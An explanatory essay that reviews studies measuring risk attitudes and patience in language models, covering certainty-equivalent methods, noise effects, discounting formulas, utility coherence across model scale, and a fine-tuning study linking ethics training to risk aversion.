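# How scale, preference training and reasoning training change measured patience and risk neutrality in language models

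## What does it mean to measure a model's patience or its attitude to risk?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People now use these models to answer questions, give financial advice and carry out tasks. Researchers have recently begun giving them choices that economists have long given human volunteers, such as between a sure payment and a gamble, or between a small payment soon and a larger one later. They use the answers to estimate two traits. Attitude to risk is how much average payoff a chooser will give up for certainty, and patience is how little a delay reduces the value a chooser places on a payoff.

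Estimates of patience and attitude to risk differ between models, and they change with model size and training method. The changes could mean that models are developing coherent preferences, repeating textbook answers from their training text, or applying one simple calculation in more situations. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the experiments measure.

### A sure amount against a gamble

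A gamble that pays 20 tokens with 50% probability and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. The expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A risk-neutral chooser judges a gamble only by its expected value, however spread out the outcomes are. A risk-averse chooser would accept some sure amount below 10 tokens instead of this gamble, while a risk-seeking one would require more than 10. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble.

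An experimenter can simply ask for it. A prompt in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model $100 of capital and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble, as a single number. More often, researchers infer the figure from a series of choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, set the gamble above against a sure 5 tokens, then 6, then 7, and so on up to 15. They put each of the eleven pairs to each model 50 times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can bring different answers. For every sure amount x they counted how often the model took it, and through these shares they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

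Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

The certainty equivalent is the point where the curve crosses 50%, which is x = −β₀/β₁.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this came to 7.57 tokens. The model's choices were therefore risk averse: it gave up about 2.4 tokens of expected value for certainty. Economists often restate such a figure as a coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, written γ. The formula assigns each payoff x a utility, meaning a number for how much the payoff is worth to the chooser:

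u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

At γ = 0, utility rises in a straight line with the payoff and the chooser is risk neutral. As γ increases, the curve bends more and each extra token adds less utility. If a chooser is indifferent between a sure 7.57 tokens and the gamble, then 7.57^(1−γ) = 0.5 × 20^(1−γ), so 1−γ = ln 0.5 / ln(7.57/20) ≈ 0.71, and γ is about 0.29. This coefficient re-expresses the indifference point, assuming that a utility function of this shape describes the chooser. Mikaelson and colleagues did not fit γ because, in their view, the existing literature does not support a single stable utility function across models.

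A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9 tokens and refuses it when the sure amount is 11. At 10, the two options are worth the same. If the chooser takes the sure amount in that case, all the switching happens between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5, the value that Mikaelson and colleagues treat as perfect neutrality. Converting 9.5 directly into γ would give roughly 0.07, which looks like slight risk aversion but results only from the spacing of the offers.

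### Consistency, expected utility and risk neutrality

Discussions of "rational" models tend to treat three properties as one. The least demanding is consistency. A consistent model gives the same answer when the question is repeated or reworded, or the options are reordered, and it switches from the gamble to the sure amount only once as the sure amount rises. Many models have failed to meet even this standard. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) analysed a model's choices about gambles only if the model switched in an orderly way, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, of the nine models tested, did so.

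The expected utility property is a stronger condition, which holds when a chooser values every gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Utility can be a curve, and risk neutrality is the special case in which it is a straight line. Suppose utility is u(x) = √x, a concave function, which flattens as x grows. The gamble on 20 tokens then has expected utility 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24, the same as the utility of a sure 5 tokens, since √5 ≈ 2.24. This chooser satisfies the expected utility property exactly but is strongly risk averse.

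Consistent choices also need not have the expected utility property. A chooser might value tokens linearly but treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Its certainty equivalent for the same 50% chance of 20 tokens is 0.25 × 20 = 5, which matches the square-root chooser's, and its answers may be fully consistent. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to use a gamble whose worse outcome is more than zero. For an even chance of 20 or 5 tokens, the square-root chooser's certainty equivalent is 11.25. The other chooser treats the 5 tokens as certain and adds a quarter of the extra 15, so its certainty equivalent is 8.75.

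A ladder built on one even-odds gamble cannot separate a model's dislike of risk from the shape of its utility for the good on offer. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they used even odds throughout and did not try to separate the two. So a rise in the certainty equivalent from 7.57 to 9.5 is a move toward risk neutrality, but other tests are needed to tell whether it is also a move toward expected utility.

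### How noise can pass for neutrality

A model that doesn't understand the question and answers at random can look risk-neutral. If it is asked to name a value for the gamble, its answers will be spread evenly between 0 and 20 and average 10, which is the gamble's expected value. On the eleven-step ladder, it will take the sure amount 5.5 times on average, while a risk-neutral chooser takes it 5 or 6 times, depending on how it breaks the tie. The random answers look neutral because they average out to the middle of the scale, where the experimenter happened to put the expected value.

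Economists first met this problem in studies of people. Several studies had found that people who scored lower on tests of cognitive ability were more risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, suspected that the low scorers were only making more mistakes. They gave a large Danish sample two lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery twice on one list and five times on the other. If that person instead picks at random with probability e on each row, the expected number of safe choices is 2 + 3e on the first list and still 5 on the second. A completely random chooser (e = 1) makes five safe choices on average on both lists, and so looks risk averse on the first and risk neutral on the second.

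Higher ability went with fewer safe choices on the first experiment's lists (a correlation of −0.07) and with more on the second's (0.11). Once Andersson and colleagues let the amount of error vary with ability, no significant relation between ability and risk aversion remained. The correlations are small, but the reversal is hard to explain except by differences in error. Small and old language models plausibly err more than large and new ones, so a trend in measured risk aversion across models may be a trend in error.

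Noise also makes a real attitude to risk look closer to neutral than it is. On the token ladder, an error-free chooser with a certainty equivalent of 7.5 takes the sure amount 8 times out of 11. If it picks at random half the time, the expected count falls to 6.75, even though its underlying preference hasn't changed.

Errors affect the 50% crossing point less than they affect a simple count, since symmetrical errors flatten the curve without moving the true crossing much. But when the answers are entirely random, the curve is flat, β₁ is near zero, and the ratio −β₀/β₁ can take almost any value. For this reason, when Mikaelson and colleagues pool results into a profile of each model, they exclude cases in which the share of sure choices clearly drops as the sure amount rises. They also exclude cases in which a model takes the sure option at the lowest sure amount or the gamble at the highest.

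A rate near 50% doesn't have to come from randomness. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B, $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. The model chose the late payment 47–53% of the time. Its choice followed the order in which the options were listed, so averaging across the two orders produced a rate that looked like indifference.

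One remedy is to estimate noise separately from attitude to risk. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) fits a decisiveness parameter alongside the risk parameters, with values near zero representing random choice. Estimating risk and noise jointly helps, but a problem remains in the form of the most common statistical models. These models add random error to the difference in utility between two options, and a more concave utility function can shrink that difference until the error largely determines the choice. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) examines how the more risk-averse of two people can therefore make the riskier choice more often, even when noise is equal.

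### A smaller payment sooner, a larger one later

The standard test of patience works the same way. The chooser picks between a smaller payment at an early date and a larger one at a later date, and the experimenter varies the amounts until the choice flips. Ross and colleagues adapted this test for language models. Their later payment is always $1,000, at delays from one month to 50 years, and the immediate payment ranges from $1,000 down to nothing. They asked each question 100 times and took the switch to be the immediate payment that the model chose half the time. That payment is the present value of $1,000 at that delay. A curve fitted to the present values gives a discount rate, which is how fast a payoff loses value with waiting, so a lower rate means more patience.

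Two formulas compete for the shape of that curve. With A for the amount, D for the delay and V for the value now, they are:

exponential: V = A·exp(−rD)

hyperbolic: V = A/(1 + kD)

Suppose a chooser is indifferent between $800 now and $1,000 in a year. The exponential rate r is then ln(1000/800) ≈ 0.22 per year, and the hyperbolic rate k is 0.25 per year. The two formulas agree at one year because both rates were fitted to that choice, but at ten years the exponential formula values the $1,000 at about $107 and the hyperbolic one at about $286. A discount rate therefore means little without its formula. It also needs a unit of time, since 0.25 per year is about 0.0007 per day.

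The formulas also differ on whether preferences can reverse as payments move further into the future. If the same chooser is offered $100 now or $120 in a year, the later sum is worth $96 today under both formulas, so the chooser takes the $100. If both payments are then delayed by ten more years, the hyperbolic values are $28.57 for the smaller sum and $32 for the larger, so the chooser now prefers the larger. Under the exponential formula, the larger sum is still worth 96% of the smaller however long the added delay, so the preference cannot reverse. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes such reversals as well documented and notes that a single exponential rate cannot produce them. Economists have kept the exponential form as their benchmark because it is time-consistent, meaning that a plan made today will still seem right when the time comes to carry it out.

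Estimates of patience depend on attitude to risk. For someone with concave utility, doubling a payment less than doubles its value, so reluctance to wait for a larger payment may reflect that curvature rather than impatience. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) derives a correction for a chooser who spends each payment on arrival and has no other income. The annual discount rate is (1−γ) × ln(x₂/x₁) divided by the gap in years between the sooner payment x₁ and the later payment x₂. For a chooser indifferent between $800 and $1,000 a year later, the rate is 0.22 under risk neutrality (γ = 0) but 0.16 if γ = 0.29. Two models that give identical answers about time can therefore get different discount rates because their answers about gambles differ. The correction shrinks as the chooser's other consumption grows. It is unclear what the correction should be for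 a language model, which consumes nothing, so its discount rate is best read as a summary of its choices.

### What theory leaves open

Textbooks mostly supply constraints rather than a right answer to compare the models with. Expected utility theory allows any degree of risk aversion, since it does not fix the shape of the utility function, but it does constrain choices over small stakes. The square-root chooser who valued the gamble at 5 tokens started with none. If that chooser started with 10,000 tokens, the certainty equivalent would rise to 9.9975, because even a curved utility function is nearly straight over so short a range. Cohen and colleagues note that people nonetheless show risk aversion over small gambles, against the theory. For a model playing for a few tokens, near-neutrality is the normative answer only if we assume that the model already has plenty of tokens, or ought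 to behave as if it did.

The exponential model constrains patience even less, since it requires a constant discount rate but allows any value. Choices over money are more constrained, though, because people can borrow and lend. Suppose anyone can do so at 5%, and the choice is $100 now or $110 in a year. Even a very impatient person should choose the $110 and borrow against it, which gives them almost $105 to spend today. On this argument, choices over money reveal the market interest rate and almost nothing about the chooser's patience.

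People do not seem to behave this way. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, paid subjects by instant bank transfer to make the borrowing-and-lending strategy as easy and obvious as possible, and still found evidence against people using it. The argument can still describe how people should choose, but applying it requires an interest rate, and Ross and colleagues grant that there is no general agreement on a rational discount rate. A model can compute a gamble's expected value from the numbers in the prompt, but a prompt that offers only a choice between two dated payments doesn't give it an interest rate.

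### How developers train models, and what comparisons can isolate

Developers train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, which produces a base model. They then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on example responses so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. The next stage is preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and adjusts the language model directly on the judged pairs. Many recent models then go through reasoning training, in which they learn to write out steps before answering. This is usually reinforcement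 learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The written steps are called the chain of thought, and they may not show what caused the answer.

Ge and colleagues describe the models' training as a "soup of training methods" and point out that developers do not explicitly design these models to maximise expected payoff. Any attitude to risk the models show is a by-product. To find which method is responsible, researchers compare models that differ in as few respects as possible, though some of the available pairs are much more closely matched than others.

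Successive generations of a product are the easiest models to get, but the differences between them are the hardest to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Their results show how the models people use have changed, but each release may change the model's size, data and training at the same time. Newer training text may also contain more discussion of these experiments.

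Comparing a base model with its tuned version is much cleaner, since both share the same first stage of training. But the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training unless the developer publishes the model after each step. A base model also continues text and may not answer the question, so the experimenter often has to word its prompt differently, and some of the measured gap may be noise.

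To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers can compare a reasoning model, which has had a substantial amount of it, with a conversational model from the same line, which has not. Ge and colleagues used such pairs from the open families Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. The two models in a pair may differ in training data as well as in method, and the reasoning model usually writes far more before giving its final answer. Experimenters can partly separate the effect of this extra writing from the effect of the training by asking the conversational model to write out its steps.

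Scale means the number of a model's adjustable parameters and the computing power spent on training it. The natural way to study its effect is to compare models of different sizes within one family, because they share a developer and roughly the same training recipe, though developers sometimes train the small models on the output of the large ones. Studies that cover many families often rank models by a general capability score instead, which rises with better training as well as with size. Small models also make more mistakes, which can make them look more or less risk averse than larger models in the same family, depending on where the experimenter placed the expected value on the list.

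## Do larger models come closer to expected value?

The main evidence on this question concerns expected utility rather than expected value. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the choices of more capable language models fit a single utility function better, and that the utility these models assign to a gamble is closer to the average utility of its outcomes. However, the utility functions in the same paper are sharply curved, so a model that followed them faithfully would be very risk averse rather than risk neutral.

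### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some are gifts to the model, such as a kayak or $500,000, and others are public events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and ran the experiment on 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary.

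The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers put only 8,965 of these to a model, favouring pairs whose utilities looked close and outcomes that they had rarely compared. They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

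where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. To check that the fit captured more than noise, the researchers used it to predict choices on pairs that they had held back.

The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices. The version of *Utility Engineering* presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 reports 50.3% for a simulated coin-flipper put through the same procedure.

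Preference cycles also became rarer as models grew. A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which no utility function can represent. Deciding each of the three pairs by coin flip would produce a cycle one time in four. Mazeika and colleagues put the probability below 1% for the largest models.

More capable models were also more decisive, but this is harder to interpret. A model that always answers "A" averages 50–50 across both orders of the options, as Qwen3-4B did with dated payments, and Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000, so $3,000 does look like its point of indifference. But a small model that always answers "A" because it hasn't understood the question would also average 50–50.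 More capable models may therefore be more decisive partly because they understand the questions better.

### From sure outcomes to gambles

A model can rank 500 sure outcomes perfectly and still handle gambles badly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out the four conditions that together guarantee expected utility, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity requires that, when one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equal in value to it. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options leaves the preference unchanged. The cycle counts and the fit to sure outcomes are evidence only about completeness and transitivity.

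Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, among the outcomes models chose between. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The two numbers are equal if the expected utility property holds. The average gap between them was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

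The researchers found the same trend, with a weaker correlation of −0.68, for lotteries whose probabilities the prompt does not state. For example, the utility a model assigns to a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should match the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by probability. The researchers think this shows that capable models do more than plug given probabilities into a formula.

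The shrinking gap has two weaknesses as evidence about risk. Mazeika and colleagues measured only its absolute size, so we cannot tell whether weaker models undervalue or overvalue gambles. Part of the trend may also be a decline in noise, because erratic answers make the estimates on both sides of the comparison less accurate, which widens the gap even if a model does not systematically depart from expected utility.

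### A benchmark score is not a size

Mazeika and colleagues describe these trends as effects of scale, but their charts plot them against MMLU accuracy, not parameter count. Models with more parameters often don't have higher MMLU accuracy. In their ordering by MMLU, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters ranks above Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion, and Llama 3.3 ranks above Llama 3.1 even though both have 70 billion. The correlations therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

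The choice of benchmark may also matter, because MMLU and the preference test both require a model to read several options and pick one. A model that is bad at this format will do badly on both, whatever its preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues could have compared sizes within a single open model family. They had seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but their main correlations pool all the families. Their closest test to a within-family comparison used three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance on the smallest models, and its accuracy rose with size until it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to choices. The three models come from different releases (Llama 3.2, 3.1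 and 3.3), so size isn't the only difference between them.

### What a logarithmic curve implies for a gamble

Risk neutrality requires a straight-line utility function as well as the expected utility property. Mazeika and colleagues found something very different when they varied quantities of goods such as human lives or years of healthy life. For N units of a good, the utilities often followed a logarithmic curve closely:

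U(N) = a ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from 10 units to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. Now suppose that a model with this utility function also has the expected utility property, and offer it an even chance of 1 unit or 100 units. The utility of the gamble is

0.5 × [a ln(1) + b] + 0.5 × [a ln(100) + b] = a ln(10) + b

which is the utility of 10 units for certain. The expected value is 50.5 units, so the model would give up about four-fifths of it to avoid the gamble. Such a model would score perfectly on the test of the expected utility property, with a gap of zero. In the terms of the relative risk aversion formula, logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1, while GPT-4.1's choices on the token ladder gave about 0.29.

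The figure of 10 units combines two of the paper's findings and was not itself measured. The curve may also not apply to gambles, because Mazeika and colleagues fitted it to guaranteed quantities. Ranking those quantities shows which ones a model prefers, but not by how much. The spacing between the fitted utilities instead comes from how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another. If its choices distinguish 100 units from 10 about as reliably as 10 from 1, the curve will be logarithmic. That shape may reflect how the model handles numbers rather than how much it values extra units.

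The curve also cannot hold all the way down to zero, where the logarithm falls to minus infinity. A model that followed it to zero would prefer any guaranteed positive number of tokens, however small, to a gamble with a 50% chance of getting none, and GPT-4.1 did not do that. So I would not read the calculation as a forecast of how a large model will value a gamble, but it does show that closeness to expected utility is not evidence of closeness to expected value.

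### Does coherence keep growing with size?

Later work confirms that utility functions fit the choices of recent models well but gives less support to the claim about size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%, slightly above the 93.4% of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger. Because every model scored between 93% and 96%, this test can do little to distinguish large models from small ones.

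Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test from the same set of outcomes. They built a seven-step ladder around each of 100 statements, with three less desirable versions below the original and three more desirable versions above it. They then paired every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should not choose that alternative over an improved version of the statement. A model passes on a given ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder statement never falls as the statement improves.

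With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model, nano, passed 25.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the mid-sized mini and 41.3% for the full-size model. Switching reasoning on raised all three rates, but mini still passed more often than the full-size model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed 60.0% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with size, though they note that training small models on the output of large ones makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

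The pass rate is flawed because it counts a flat curve as a pass. A model that rejects all seven versions of a statement every time therefore passes, since its curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but showed a statistically significant upward trend in only 58.0% of cases, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning off had a low pass rate but showed such a trend in 86.1% of cases. Firm answers, as well as coherent ones, therefore seem to raise the pass rate.

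When Ajayi and colleagues instead asked the GPT-5.4 models to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, accuracy did rise with size, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0%. This task is much closer to the comparisons Mazeika and colleagues used. I think larger models are better at ranking outcomes one pair at a time, but it is unclear whether their rankings become more consistent with one another beyond a fairly modest size. Neither of the 2026 papers repeats the lottery test, so the evidence for the claim about expected utility still comes from the original models.

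### Larger models that answer more like people

A second line of work appears to show the opposite. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models 16 classic psychology questions. They chose a large recent model, a smaller recent model and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions concern preferences, including attitudes to risk and delay. The other ten concern beliefs, such as whether a small hospital or a large one will record more days with an unusual share of boys among its newborns. They asked every question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) and other.

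On the preference questions, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus, the large model, gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, against three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On the belief questions, more advanced models gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Across the four families, the estimated changes in the share of answers, in percentage points, were:

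| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent large model against older model | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Recent large model against recent smaller model | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

The usual standard errors for the preference estimates are unreliable because the thousands of answers come from only six questions. The size comparison also treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although OpenAI released it later and it scores higher on MMLU. The 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3 offer the cleanest comparison because they have similar architectures and training data, but the estimates in the table pool all four model families.

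Bini and colleagues found some support in a second task, which only the six models that accept images could do. They showed these models price charts for 1,000 stocks and asked how much of an endowment to invest. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on the chart were good ones. The coefficient on this visual salience was higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones, though the difference for GPT was not significant. For GPT and Gemini, it was negative for the smaller model and closer to zero for the larger one. Only the larger Claude model clearly responded to salience as people do.

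### Do the two findings conflict?

These results don't conflict, because the six preference questions don't measure distance from expected value, and human-like answers to them don't imply worse adherence to expected utility across gambles in general. The first question, for example, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and has two versions. In one, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a sure $500. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Both versions offer the same choice in final wealth, since the sure option always leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000.

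Most people take the sure option when the choice involves a gain but gamble when it involves a loss, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions every time. Bini and colleagues count that as the rational answer, so "rational" here means consistently risk averse. A risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent in both versions, because every option is worth $1,500 on average. If it broke the ties by choosing as most people do, Bini and colleagues would classify its answers as human-like and irrational.

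The probability-weighting question has the same limitation because it offers a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 and a sure $5, then repeats the choice with losses. Three other questions don't involve gambles with known odds. They are about driving to another shop to save $5, betting on an urn with an unknown mix of balls, and choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow.

That leaves one question with a definite answer under expected value, an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, which is worth $5 on average. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted it every time, Claude 3 Opus 34% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12%, although all four are large models from the same period.

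Both findings can be true of the same models, because a model's average error over many lotteries can shrink while it still answers inconsistently on a few questions that psychologists designed to expose human inconsistency. Both studies included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Both findings also suggest some similarity to people. Logarithmic utility resembles people's declining sensitivity to larger amounts, and Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models discount more like people do. These findings don't settle whether larger models come closer to expected value. To test that, researchers have to offer models of different sizes gambles with known expected values, as Ge and colleagues and Mikaelson and colleagues did. Their work also bears on reasoning training and model generations.

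Training text may explain the split that Bini and colleagues found, in which more capable models answer preference questions more like people and belief questions more correctly. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models have similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Discussions of a famous probability puzzle usually give the correct answer, whereas discussions of a famous preference puzzle usually report what most people chose. A model that learned from both would tend to give the correct answer to the probability puzzle and the most common human answer to the preference puzzle.

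For preferences, Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that advanced large models rely increasingly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pulls their answers toward human tastes. They did not test this. All twelve of their models, including the older ones, had some training of this kind, and all date from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning training became common. Testing the conjecture requires comparing the same model before and after preference training.

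## Does training on human preferences make models more risk averse?

Bini and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback pulls a model's answers toward human preferences, which could make it more risk averse because most people dislike risk. Experiments have not yet shown that preference training in general has this effect. The main evidence for it comes from a study that fine-tuned models on 178 ethics questions, a much smaller and narrower set of training data than developers use for preference training.

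Training can change how risk averse a model is. It can also make the model's choices more consistent, so that a single utility function predicts them better, or make the model follow prompts more closely when they tell it to be bold or careful. These changes are easy to confuse because reducing the noise in a model's choices can itself raise or lower measured risk aversion.

### Fifty models and five tasks

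Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models, from open ones with under a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model did five tasks 100 times each. It described itself as risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving, and rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. It chose how much of $10 to bet, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. It picked one of six even-odds gambles, which ranged from a sure 28 (scored 1) to an even chance of 2 or 70 (scored 6). Finally, it divided money between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds, where a score of 10 meant everything went into the fund.

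Ouyang and colleagues found that the models' rankings stayed fairly stable when the stakes were multiplied by 10 or 100, and concluded that each model has a stable "risk persona". But a model's results can differ sharply between tasks. Google's Gemma 2 9B called itself risk averse every time and never bet any of the $10, yet it rated its willingness to take risks at 6.4 out of 10 and put about 70% of its money in the stock fund.

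The $10 bet is ambiguous. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral chooser bets all $10. If "two and a half times" includes the stake, each dollar bet loses 0.175 dollars on average, and a risk-neutral chooser bets nothing. OpenAI's o1-preview bet $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85, which is possible only if nearly every answer was close to $0 or $10. A risk-neutral model would produce this pattern if its interpretation of the bet varied between answers, so a low average bet is weak evidence of risk aversion.

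Choices between gambles may also tell us little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 recent models surveys, lottery choices and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice on the dilemmas was, but the lottery choices did not. Their surveys averaged answers to 30 or 53 questions, so a single self-rating is a much cruder measure. Still, the result is a reason to take the self-ratings at least as seriously as the bets.

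Ouyang and colleagues compared the models' risk rankings with their positions on Enkrypt AI's safety leaderboard. More risk-averse models tended to rank as safer, but the relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.09 for the self-rating and 0.08 for the stock fund (a correlation of about 0.3). The models also differed in size, age and developer, so the correlation is little evidence of causation.

### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

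To test for a causal effect, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models that already followed instructions: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. The training data had 58 questions on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty. Each question came with a good answer and a bad one, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb and agreeing to. For Mistral, which they considered the least aligned of the five, they made a separate version for each goal and one trained on all three. The average scores, with no instruction about risk, were:

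| Mistral version | Self-rating (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble menu (1–6) | Stock fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmlessness | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpfulness | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honesty | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

All four tuned versions called themselves risk averse in all 100 runs, but only the version trained on all three goals was clearly more cautious on every other task. Training for helpfulness raised both the self-rating and the investment in the stock fund. At stakes of $1,000, the helpfulness version bet $569 on average, close to the original's $587, while the version trained on all three goals bet nothing. These results are too mixed to support the claim in the abstract of *AI as Decision-Maker* that alignment "systematically increases risk aversion".

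The original model's risk preference is also unclear. In one of the paper's tables, the model calls itself risk neutral in 54% of its usable answers and risk loving in 4%. In another, none of its answers are risk neutral and 61% are risk loving. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, an earlier version of the study with 30 models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) reported mostly neutral answers. The original model's averages are all within 1.3 points of what random answers would produce, which is 5 on the three scales that run to 10 and 3.5 on the menu.

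### The estimate of 2% to 8%

The study's headline figure is that a 10% increase in "ethicality" lowers risk appetite by 2% to 8%. To get it, Ouyang and colleagues compared all five models before and after training on the full set of questions. They call the method difference-in-differences, because it asks whether the models whose ethics scores changed most also changed most in their attitude to risk:

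ΔR = a + b × ΔE

Here ΔE is the change in the percentage of ethics questions a model answers correctly, and ΔR is the change in its score on a risk task. For the $10 bet, b was −0.0807, so a model whose ethics score rose by ten percentage points more than another's reduced its bet by about $0.81 more, or 8% of the $10. For the stock fund, b was −0.0255, so the same difference in ethics scores corresponded to an extra drop of about 2.6% of the full scale.

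Each regression uses more than 2,000 answers, but they come from only five models. All of a model's answers have the same ΔE, so each regression in effect fits a line to five points. The standard errors are clustered by model, but even clustered errors are unreliable with so few models. Mistral's ethics score rose by about 47 points and GPT-4o's fell by about two, so those two models have a large influence on the slope.

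The ethics scores are hard to interpret too. Each question offers a good answer and a bad one, so if the test was to choose between them, guessing would score 50%. Before fine-tuning, Mistral averaged 51% and Llama 53%. Meta had already trained that Llama model to refuse harmful requests, so a score near chance suggests it had trouble with the test's format. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning may therefore come from getting better at answering this kind of question, not from better ethics.

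The experiment also lacks a control group of models fine-tuned on a similar number of questions unrelated to ethics, so it can't separate the effect of the ethical content from that of fine-tuning a small model on very little data. Ouyang and colleagues checked that the result doesn't depend on the word "risk", which appears in some harmlessness questions but not in the helpfulness or honesty ones. They also report that the models' general abilities barely changed, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 70% to 17% on sentiment questions and from 33% to 10% on riddles. The training may therefore have damaged Mistral in ways that also affected its bets.

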